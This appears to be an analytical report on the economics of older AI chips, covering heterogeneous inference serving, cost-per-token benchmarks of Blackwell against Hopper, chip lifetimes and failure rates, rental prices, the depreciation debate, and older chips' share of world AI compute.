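Yu emphasises the comparison between the first and last rows, where the mixed group produces 81% of the baseline's output at 40.6% lower cost, or 37% more output per dollar. But the new software alone raises the output of four A100s by 54%. When both groups run that software, the mixed group produces 53% of the A100s' output at 59% of the cost, or 11% less output per dollar. For a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, adding one or two 4090s to a pair of A100s slightly reduced output, from 3,351 tokens per second to about 3,260.

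The 4090s contribute little partly because they sit idle for 60% to 70% of each cycle, after they have processed the images. HeteroServe gives them some decode work then, which raises total output by 13%. They can't take on much more because a 24 GB card has only about 4 GB left for KV caches after loading the model and can serve only 16 requests at once, compared with 64 on an A100.

*OPWEAVE* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, though a simulated one. Its system divides the work within each decode step, so that one kind of chip can handle attention and another the large matrix multiplications. The best alternative software costs up to 1.89 times as much to run on the same mixture of chips. When OpWeave runs both the original and the expanded group of chips, adding A100s to H100s makes tokens 1.14 times cheaper on average and 1.28 times cheaper at best. Adding L40S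 cards, a mid-range data-centre chip, makes them 1.04 times cheaper on average. The simulator's error is about 5%, so the L40S cards may not help at all.

Li and colleagues also derive when a mixture can help. In their simplified model, the cost of a decoded token is

cost per token = a × m + g × 2P

where a is the cost of moving one byte on the chip that handles attention, m is the size of the request's KV cache, g is the cost of one operation on the other chip, and P is the number of parameters the token uses. If one chip is cheaper on both a and g, the operator should use only that chip. A mixture helps when each chip is cheaper at one of the two. At the rental prices in the study, an A100 gives about 22% more memory bandwidth per dollar than an H100, and an H100 gives 58% more arithmetic per dollar than an A100.

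The theoretical maximum gain is (1 + √η) ÷ 2, where η measures how differently the two chips balance bandwidth and arithmetic. It is one chip's ratio of bandwidth to operation rate divided by the other's. For the H100 and A100, η is 1.93 and the limit is 1.19. Some simulated gains exceed this limit because the formula assumes a perfect separation of the two kinds of work, which neither setup achieves. For the H100 and the export-grade H20, η is about 8, so the limit is about 1.9. At the right price, an H20 could therefore be a much better partner for an H100 than an A100 is.

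The gain from hardware is similarly modest with Coral, the scheduler for assorted cloud chips. Mei and colleagues found that the cheapest way to run prefill for Qwen3 235B combined L40S cards with H100s. This gave 526 tokens per second per dollar, 9% more than the 481 from the best setup with H100s alone. Coral's much larger saving, up to 2.79 times, is relative to other schedulers that could choose from the same chips. That saving comes from using a mixed fleet better, so it matters to an operator who already has one but is not a reason to prefer old chips.

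In these tests, software choice often matters more than whether the chips match. An exception is HAWK, where output per dollar doubled, though that result depends on the low price of a new card.

### Very old chips

Chips from before 2017 can be slow at decode as well as prefill. Mo and colleagues ran OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, on an A100 and on a P100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip of 2016. The P100 was 24.5 times slower in prefill and 7.9 times slower in decode. It has about a quarter of the A100's memory bandwidth, which explains only part of the gap in decode. The P100 also lacks the matrix units that later chips use for most of a model's arithmetic, so it reaches its arithmetic limit early with a batch of 25 requests.

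Assigning decode to old chips is not always the best way to use them. Mo and colleagues tried that arrangement with Llama 70B, using A100s for prefill and a mix of RTX 3090s and P100s for decode. Their own system, Hetis, handled up to 2.25 times as many requests on the same chips. Hetis gave the P100s only attention, which needs little arithmetic, and kept the matrix multiplications on the A100s and 3090s. It also avoided storing the second copy of the model that the split arrangement requires, and that copy takes up memory the older cards need for KV caches.

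### Blackwell racks against Hopper

The experiments above mostly use models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, and older chips look much worse in benchmarks on larger models. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, runs a continuously updated benchmark called InferenceX. Its *GPU rankings* explains that the benchmark compares chips at the same writing speed per user, so a chip cannot score well by serving a huge batch too slowly to be useful. The benchmark then calculates the cost of each chip's output from an estimate of what the chip costs a large cloud company per hour. In July 2026 the estimates were $1.17 for an H100, $1.22 for an H200, $1.73 for a B200 and $1.86 for a GB200, the version of Blackwell in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks.

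The most extreme results are for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens at 54 tokens per second per user cost $0.59 on H100s and $0.082 on a GB200 rack, and at 100 tokens per second they cost $2.18 and $0.11. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* shows a sevenfold difference at 216 tokens per second for a smaller mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI.

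The differences are smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model. SemiAnalysis measured 6,519 tokens per second on each B200 and 1,848 on each H100, at 38 tokens per second per user. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*, tokens cost only about 1.5 times as much on an H200 as on a B200 at the slowest speed shown. The table gives the newer chip's advantage in each test, including SemiAnalysis' comparisons of the H200 with the H100 in *Llama 3.3 70B · Chip comparison* and of the B200 with the H200 on gpt-oss 120B. The per-chip figures for the GB200 are calculated from the costs per token and per hour.

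| Model | Newer and older chip | Tokens/s per user | Output per chip | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | H200, H100 | 58 | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | B200, H100 | 38 | 3.5× | 2.4× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | B200, H100 | 58 | 4.3× | 2.9× |
| gpt-oss 120B | B200, H200 | 86 | 5.3× | 3.8× |
| gpt-oss 120B | GB200, H100 | 216 | 12× | 7.3× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB200, H100 | 54 | 11× | 7.2× |
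| DeepSeek R1 | GB200, H100 | 100 | 32× | 20× |

Two features of the benchmark may exaggerate the largest gaps. First, the R1 and Llama tests use prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000 and count both, so about eight in nine tokens are prompt tokens, which favours chips with fast arithmetic. Second, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, when prefill and decode run on separate chips, the cost per token covers only one of the two groups and isn't directly comparable with that of an unsplit system. If the GB200 figures left out half the chips, the H100s would still cost 3.6 times as much per token as the rack at the lower speed and 10 times as much at the higher one.

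SemiAnalysis' price list does not include the A100. The A100 has slower memory and arithmetic than the H100, so it would almost certainly produce fewer tokens per chip in all of these tests.

### Why the gap exceeds the specifications

A GB200 has roughly 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit operation rate and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Neither difference is nearly large enough to explain 11 or 32 times the output per chip. Four-bit arithmetic doesn't explain it either, because SemiAnalysis ran R1 at 8 bits on both systems.

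Memory capacity explains part of the gap. At 8 bits, R1's parameters take up 671 GB, so the model needs at least two standard eight-H100 servers, which have 640 GB each. A GB200 rack has more than 13 TB, enough to hold the model and the KV caches of many users. Capacity also helps explain the H200's lead over the H100 on Llama 3.3 70B. With that model at 8 bits, an H100 has room for only three of the benchmark's 9,000-token requests at once, while an H200 has room for more than 20.

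For R1, the links between chips are probably the larger cause. Each H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with other chips in its server, but typically only about 50 GB per second with chips in another server. All 72 chips in a GB200 rack share fast NVLink connections. R1 has 61 layers, and in nearly all of them tokens travel to experts on other chips and back. Writing 100 tokens per second leaves 10 milliseconds per token, or about 0.16 milliseconds per layer, unless the software can predict several tokens in one step. The H100 system reached that speed only when limited to about 16 requests at once, compared with 333 on the GB200 system. NVIDIA promotes its racks with similar reasoning, arguing that mixture-of-experts models are better suited to large groups of chips with fast links than to small servers (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks*).

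A chip's lack of support for a number format matters more for gpt-oss 120B, which OpenAI released with most of its parameters at 4 bits. Hopper chips must do the arithmetic on those parameters at 8 or 16 bits. Similarly, the A100 doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek released R1. An operator must either convert the numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them, which halves the A100's operation rate, or convert the model to 8-bit integers and check that it still works well.

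Software widens the gap between old and new chips over time. Version 13 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, dropped support for the V100 and P100 in August 2025, so operators of those chips must stay on older versions. Engineers keep improving software for the newest chips. NVIDIA reported gains of up to 2.7 times on unchanged Blackwell Ultra chips in the April 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times in the September round. Old chips can also benefit if someone writes better software for them, as HeteroServe's 54% gain on A100s shows.

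The largest open-weight models need even more memory. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's parameters alone take up about 1.4 TB, which exceeds the combined memory of two eight-chip H100 servers. The H20 deployment of DeepSeek V4 Pro described earlier shows that older designs can still run models of this class. For V4 Pro, though, SemiAnalysis' cost comparison includes only Blackwell chips and AMD's MI355X, and some of those cannot reach 200 tokens per second per user.

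### What consumer cards can run

Memory is the main limit on consumer cards. A 32-billion-parameter model stored at about 4.5 bits per parameter takes up 18 GB, so it fits on a 32 GB RTX 5090. The card could generate up to 100 tokens per second for one user if it used its full memory bandwidth. For a model like Qwen3 32B, the remaining 14 GB would hold the KV cache for about 50,000 tokens, which is enough for one long document or a few conversations, but not for a busy service.

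OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B also fits comfortably on such a card. The 120B version takes up more than 60 GB and needs about three cards, including room for its caches. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need at least 25 cards just to hold its parameters.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open model that could run on a single high-end gaming card did as well on common benchmarks as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to these benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The estimate covers answer quality and gives little indication of how many people a card can serve. It is also more than a year old, and newer uses such as long programming tasks need far more context than a typical benchmark question.

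### Which work suits an old chip

An older or lower-grade chip comes closest to the output of a better one when the model fits on it with room to spare, most of the work is decode, and nobody needs a very fast answer. Examples include running small chatbots with short prompts and generating practice answers for reinforcement learning. For such work, an A100 can produce nearly 60% as much output as an H100, and an H20 can match the H100.

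Removing the time limit narrows the gap between older and newer chips even with a large model. In the September 2025 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA reported 1,253 tokens per second on each H200 and 4,024 on each GB200 for DeepSeek R1 when requests could wait, as in overnight processing of documents. With limits on waiting time, the figures were 556 and 2,327. The GB200 therefore produced 3.2 times as many tokens as the H200 without time limits and 4.2 times as many with them. At SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, the GB200 produced 2.1 and 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar, far smaller gaps than in the InferenceX tests of R1. The comparison is approximate, because the older chip is an H200 instead of an H100 and MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, did not verify the H200 figures.

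Newer chips also use less energy per token. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, and a GB200 rack draws roughly 120, or about 1.7 per chip. At the MLPerf rates measured without time limits, a million tokens take about 0.28 kilowatt-hours on the H200s and 0.12 on the GB200s, so the H200s use about 2.5 times as much energy. Converge Digest cites a much larger figure from SemiAnalysis, up to 50 times as much output per megawatt for the GB300 as for Hopper, but that is a best case and a poor guide to ordinary work.

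Older chips are inefficient at running large mixture-of-experts models at high speeds and agents that repeatedly read long texts. This disadvantage will grow as operators install NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had up to 3.7 times the output of the GB300 in their first MLPerf results in September 2026.

A chip can also be so slow that it is hardly worth using. Mei and colleagues tested Coral in simulation on a cluster designed for an earlier system, Helix. The cluster had 4 A100s, 6 V100s, 16 L4s and 38 T4s (an inference card from 2018). Helix used all 64 chips to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and took a median of 0.73 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take about six minutes. Coral left all six V100s idle and delivered 26% more output at 21% lower cost.

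## How long do AI chips stay in use?

AI chips leave service in stages. Developers typically stop using a chip design for their largest training runs about four years after its release. Most of the chips still work then, and running inference on them makes sense as long as they earn more than they cost to run. Published lifetimes range from one to ten years, largely because they measure different things.

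### Use in frontier training

Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For five designs, starting with the V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

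The analysis leaves out any chip design used to train a frontier model within the previous seven months, because developers might still use it again. Historically, 95% of the gaps between frontier training runs on the same design were shorter than seven months. This exclusion avoids counting lifespans that have not ended, but it could bias the median downwards, since a design still used to train frontier models after five years would not be counted.

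Five designs are also a small sample. Epoch AI was unsure which chips had trained 9 of the 88 frontier models, and could not rule out that this affected the result. Developers often publish models weeks or months after training ends, so the measured lifespans are slightly too long. When Epoch AI included every notable model, not just the largest, the median lifespan for nine recent designs was only 2.1 years, because the list included unpopular chips that few developers used.

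The 3.9 years are counted from the design's release, not from the purchase of a particular chip. An A100 bought two years after release would have had about two years of frontier training left. The H100 first shipped in late 2022, so by the median it would leave frontier training around the end of 2026.

Chips that leave frontier training usually move to other work. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told Latitude Media (2026) that whoever is doing the training will want the newest chips and a new site for them. The old site, which may have a gigawatt of capacity, will then probably serve models to users.

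### How long a chip works

A widely repeated figure for the failure rate of H100s is 9% a year. It comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of these stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At the same rate, these 220 stops would become about 9 a year for every 100 chips.

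Meta was counting interruptions to a training job, not dead chips. The chips worked in step, so an error on one could halt all the others. Many errors clear after a restart, and one bad chip can stop the job several times. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Some of the chips may have needed replacing later, but the count does not show how many.

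Meta's later experience supports this reading. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight chips per server. Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth after Meta fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning chips more aggressively.

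GPU replacements were much rarer than critical errors on Delta, a University of Illinois research computing cluster studied by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in those 895 days, about 3,700 for every chip replaced.

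If 9% of chips failed each year, 57% would still work after six years, compared with at least 95% at Delta's failure rates.

Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s, so Delta provides no good evidence that H100s need replacing sooner. The A100s were also busy only about half the time, and the H100s less, so a chip that runs inference constantly may wear out faster. 895 days is also too short to show what happens in a chip's sixth or eighth year.

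Newer chips may have more memory trouble. On Delta, H100s averaged about one uncorrectable memory error per 10 years of operation, compared with one per 32 years for A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, which is 96 GB compared with the A100's 40 GB. Both chips have 512 spare rows of memory to replace rows that fail, so the H100 has fewer spares per gigabyte. Memory was also the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's later job. The newest chips have far more memory than the H100.

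Failure rates are much higher in other fleets, though these rates cover hardware in general. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), the failure rate of one Meta cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. Faulty network links on a few servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. Operators can repair most of these faults, so the rates are a poor guide to how quickly a fleet shrinks.

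Some forecasts use hardware failure rates to estimate how quickly compute depreciates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes a depreciation rate of 0.3 a year. The figure comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That average probably covers only the GPUs that failed. In *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of the Titan data, only 22% of 19,319 GPUs had a recorded failure. At a rate of 0.3 a year, 22% would have failed within ten months. Titan also had an unusual defect. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), both main types of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU boards.

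Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer whose operator doesn't rent out chips for profit, provides better evidence on long service. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), Jean Zay's GPUs do intensive work for five to six years, when they are in use 85% to 94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more years. The assessment assumes a total life of ten years.

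### Rent and running costs

A chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs in electricity, space and upkeep, unless better hardware could use the same space and power. The purchase price doesn't affect this decision because the owner has already paid it.

In the newsletter article *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. Nearly all of the running cost is colocation, the charge for space in a data centre, and only about $0.05 is electricity. The electricity figure is plausible but low. NVIDIA's eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so $0.05 per chip-hour implies a price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price would raise the running cost to only about $0.45 an hour.

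An owner pays for colocation even when nobody is renting the chip. If customers rent it 70% of the time, the owner must charge about $0.57 an hour to break even. Amazon Web Services charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli calculates that the rent has since fallen by 18% a year. At that pace, A100s would stop covering their running costs between about 2029 and 2031, nine to eleven years after launch.

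Rents do not fall steadily, however, as the H100 shows. The table gives Zeoli's figures, some of which come from SemiAnalysis.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

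Spot and contract prices are not directly comparable, but one-year contract prices alone rose 38% in five months. A forecast made in October 2025 from the price trend up to then would have put the H100's retirement far too early.

How quickly a chip pays for itself also depends on when it was bought. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, netted $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. At the March 2026 contract price, the same chip would net about $12,000 a year and take more than three years to pay for itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates a payback period of about one year for a data centre built with NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. That estimate has a wide margin of error and uses on-demand prices, which are usually higher than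 those in long contracts.

Used chips sell for little compared with what they rent for. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running models on discarded hardware, found V100s on eBay for $60 and 40 GB A100s for $1,900 in March 2026, down 99.4% and 84.2% from their original prices. At Zeoli's rents and 70% use, an A100 would net between $2,700 and $6,200 a year, more than its purchase price. Buyers would bid up the price of used chips if they could easily rent them out, but a bare chip still needs a server, a network, powered data-centre space and paying customers. Most of an old chip's value therefore seems to depend on its already being installed.

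### What cloud companies report

The companies that own the most AI chips say their older ones are still in heavy use. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA chips, announced an A100 contract that runs into 2029 and said it was largely sold out of older chips. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, had earlier told CNBC that a batch of H100s from an expired contract was immediately rebooked at 95% of the original price, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

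Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports that Garman, the head of AWS, said at a Cisco event in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server and was sold out of them. The main reason was that demand exceeds supply. ServerNews reports that Garman also gave a technical reason, which is that newer AI chips do arithmetic at lower precision, so some customers with scientific workloads cannot move to Blackwell. Vahdat said in 2025 that Google was running seven generations of its TPUs and that the seven- and eight-year-old ones were fully utilised.

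All these speakers benefit if investors believe chips last a long time. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips and lost $626 million in the quarter it was reporting. ServerNews suggests Garman and Vahdat may have been trying to calm investors who fear that expensive chips will be worthless in two or three years.

The statements also cover less than they seem to. AWS first offered A100s in 2020, so its oldest were just over five years old when Garman spoke. The nine years often quoted for CoreWeave's contract are counted from the chip design's launch, so the chips themselves may be younger. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that chips coming up for renewal are "a very limited part of our fleet", so a few good renewals don't show what will happen when the contracts for most of the fleet end.

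Intrator said that older chips rent for as much as they did "years ago" or more, while Agrawal compared current prices only with those of about a year ago. Agrawal's version fits the market data better, since an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in 2023. Still, a signed contract that runs into 2029 is stronger evidence than a general claim about demand, because a customer has agreed to pay.

Growth in inference helps explain why customers want these chips. According to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), inference accounts for more than half of the compute CoreWeave's customers use. When chips come off contract, CoreWeave also plans to use them for its own inference service, which sells model output instead of renting out chips.

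Cloud companies do retire old chips, but later than the shorter estimates suggest. Microsoft Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after the chip's launch and a month after NVIDIA dropped support for it in its programming toolkit. Google Cloud closed its last P100 instances in September 2026, when the chip was about ten years old. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason for either retirement.

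### The depreciation dispute

In a company's accounts, depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its expected life. A $40,000 chip adds $6,667 to annual costs if depreciated over six years, or $13,333 if depreciated over three. A longer schedule therefore raises profits at first and lowers them later.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argues that large technology companies depreciate AI chips over too many years. His main argument is that they assume lives of five or six years when NVIDIA releases a new architecture roughly every year. Burry estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and has called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as Ma (2025) reports in *What happens to old AI chips?*

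In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Kshirsagar goes further and puts the useful life at one to three years. The argument is partly economic and partly physical. The physical part relies on an unnamed Google architect, who said that heat and electrical stress wear out heavily used GPUs in one to two years, or three at most. That claim is hard to reconcile with Delta, Jean Zay or Google's own old TPUs, even allowing for Google's interest in long lifetimes.

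The economic argument is much stronger. If a new chip is several times faster, customers may have little reason to rent an old one that still works. Kshirsagar cites a four- to fivefold inference advantage for Blackwell over the H100, and the SemiAnalysis benchmarks described earlier show even larger gaps on some models.

Those benchmarks also show how far rents could fall if new chips became plentiful. On DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens per second per user, a GB200 does the work of about 11 H100s. If competition pushed the GB200's rent down to its estimated full cost of $1.86 an hour, an H100 would be worth only $0.16 an hour for this work, less than the $0.40 it costs to run. On Llama 3.3 70B at 38 tokens per second, the same calculation with a B200 gives $0.49, just above the H100's running cost. H100s rent for several times these amounts, so their current value depends heavily on the shortage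 of newer chips. If the shortage ended, owners would probably keep some H100s running for small models and slow work and switch off many of the rest.

Alpine Macro, a research firm, doubts that this will happen soon. According to Ma, its analysts argue that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, that inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, and that China will absorb many older chips. The software gains do little to help old chips compete, since new software speeds up new chips too. The other two arguments depend on demand continuing to outgrow supply.

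Amazon moved somewhat closer to the critics' position when it cut the depreciation period for some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, effective January 2025. It said that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Lenders are even more cautious. Zeoli reports that loans backed by GPUs are usually repaid over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract.

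Zeoli considers six years a reasonable lifetime but objects to depreciating chips by the same amount every year. An H100 bought in 2023 would earn half of its six-year total in the first two years, so equal depreciation makes profits look too high while a fleet is young. A fast-growing company always has a young fleet, which can hide the problem for years.

Depreciation schedules don't determine when chips leave service. A company could scrap its chips before they are fully written off, or write them off over three years and run them for eight. Burry could be right about profits even if most of today's chips are still running inference in 2030.

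### Power

Limits on electricity and cooling keep some old chips in use and lead owners to retire others. Many older data halls use air cooling and can supply about 20 kilowatts to each rack, according to Tom's Hardware. That is enough for three eight-chip A100 servers. Blackwell's 72-chip racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an owner can't install them in the same hall without rebuilding its power supply and cooling. Until then, the owner may have to choose between running A100s there and leaving the hall empty.

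When power is scarce, operators who can choose have reason to prefer newer chips. One GB200 chip draws roughly as much power as two A100s with their share of the server. At Zeoli's prices, two fully rented A100s earn $1.24 to $2.36 an hour above their running costs. Replacing them pays if the GB200 rents for more than about $3.10 to $4.20 an hour, which is its own cost of $1.86 plus the income lost from the A100s. A chip that does the work of several H100s should rent for well above that while H100s rent for more than $2 an hour. Rebuilding the hall would raise the threshold, and the operator also has to obtain the new chips.

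Power is scarce. In August 2026, for example, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation. Such a shortage gives a company a strong reason to keep every working data hall full, but also to use each new megawatt for the chips that earn the most from it.

Newer chips' advantage per unit of energy can be fairly small, though. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value of a model's work, minus the cost of running it, per megajoule of electricity. For Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to fit on one chip, the result was $536 on a B200, $402 on an H100 and $391 on an H200. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the B200's lead of about a third may be partly chance. The result was only $124 on AMD's MI350X, which is also newer than the H100. Running the model on eight H100s instead of one cut the value per megajoule from $402 to $123, a much larger difference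 than between the H100 and the B200. An operator short of power could therefore gain more by running each small model on a single old chip than by replacing the old chips.

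## How much do older and lower-grade chips add to the world's AI compute?

A100s and H20s account for only about 3% of the combined operations per second of the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Most of them probably still work, but companies have since bought a great many faster chips. They account for about 11% of the combined memory bandwidth, and most of the difference between the two shares comes from the H20.

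### How Epoch AI estimates the total

NVIDIA does not publish regular sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from the AI processor and server revenue that the company reports every quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what NVIDIA tells investors about its sales, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold. It multiplies that number by the chip's H100e rating to get the compute.

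In the year to January 2025, the H20 brought in about 13% of NVIDIA's $102.3 billion in compute revenue, or $13.3 billion. At an average price of about $12,200, that comes to 1.1 million chips. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so together they add about 160,000 H100e. The full model, which also removes software and cloud revenue, gives 960,000 H20s for calendar year 2024. Reuters reported an analyst estimate of about a million.

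Prices are a large source of uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the average A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and the average H100 or H200 at $22,000 to $35,000, depending on the year. It runs the calculation many times with different values from these ranges. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's Blackwell figure is right, the model undercounts Blackwell chips by about 460,000, which have the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. That is more than twice the combined computing power of all the A100s and H20s in the database.

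Epoch AI uses different methods for other makers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that manages their production. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides it by a price per chip, estimated from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's February 2026 statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million, so the correction lowered its compute estimate by about 740,000 H100e, again more than the compute of all the A100s and H20s.

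When Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared in January 2026, the total was more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies had bought roughly 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026, including about 8 million in the last three months. That fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in those three months. This is about a quarter of the 8 million, and Google owned about the same share of the world's AI compute at the end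 of 2025.

### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for other makers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which helps show how much this omits, put the combined 16-bit rate of NVIDIA's AI chips at the end of 2021 at about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a third of it from the V100's generation. In the 8-bit unit, that is about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of 20 million.

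Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. Chips sold by the end of 2023 account for 1.57 million H100 equivalents, so the total would fall by only 8% even if owners had scrapped all of them. An earlier estimate did subtract failed chips. Its total for the end of 2024 was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s assuming an average lifespan of 3 years, and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s assuming 9 years. The total grew by a factor of 2.3 a year in both cases.

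Epoch AI also sets sales of lower-end data-centre cards such as the L40 to zero, so its model counts revenue from them as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. At 2023 prices, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 H100s, so this error is small.

Consumer graphics cards may be the largest omission from the usual compute totals, measured by nominal capacity. NVIDIA took in about $309 billion from data centres between February 2022 and October 2025. Other products brought in roughly a tenth of its revenue in recent years, or about $34 billion over the same period. An RTX 5090 cost about $2,000 at launch and counts as 0.21 H100e, so the whole $34 billion would buy about 3.6 million H100e of these cards. Very little of this is available for AI services, because most of the cards are in gaming PCs and the money also bought professional graphics cards and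 chips for cars. But the omitted capacity is still sizeable, and some of it can run small models.

Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller makers, whose chips it thinks provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute in total. One is Meta, which had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips by March 2026. Most are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's operation rate.

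### Why older chips are a small share

Suppose the stock of chips, measured in H100e, grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any. The chips that are more than k years old today are exactly those that already existed k years ago. The stock was smaller then by a factor of g multiplied by itself k times, so

share of the stock older than k years = 1 ÷ gᵏ

Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up 1 ÷ 3.3², or about 9%, of the total, and chips more than four years old make up less than 1%. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 2.7 to 4.1, which puts the share from chips more than two years old between 6% and 14%.

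The table shows how quickly the answer changes when growth slows. The 2.5 is the recent growth rate of quarterly sales, and the stock's growth rate will approach it if sales keep growing at that pace. The 2.3 is Epoch AI's earlier estimate for NVIDIA chips between 2019 and 2024. The last row assumes that sales have been constant for a long time and that owners retire every chip after six years.

| Growth of the stock | Over 1 year old | Over 2 years | Over 3 years | Over 4 years |
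|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 2.3 times a year | 43% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| No growth | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Service life makes almost no difference in the first row, because chips more than four years old are such a small part of the stock. In the last row, cutting it from six years to three would reduce chips more than two years old from 67% of the stock to 33%.

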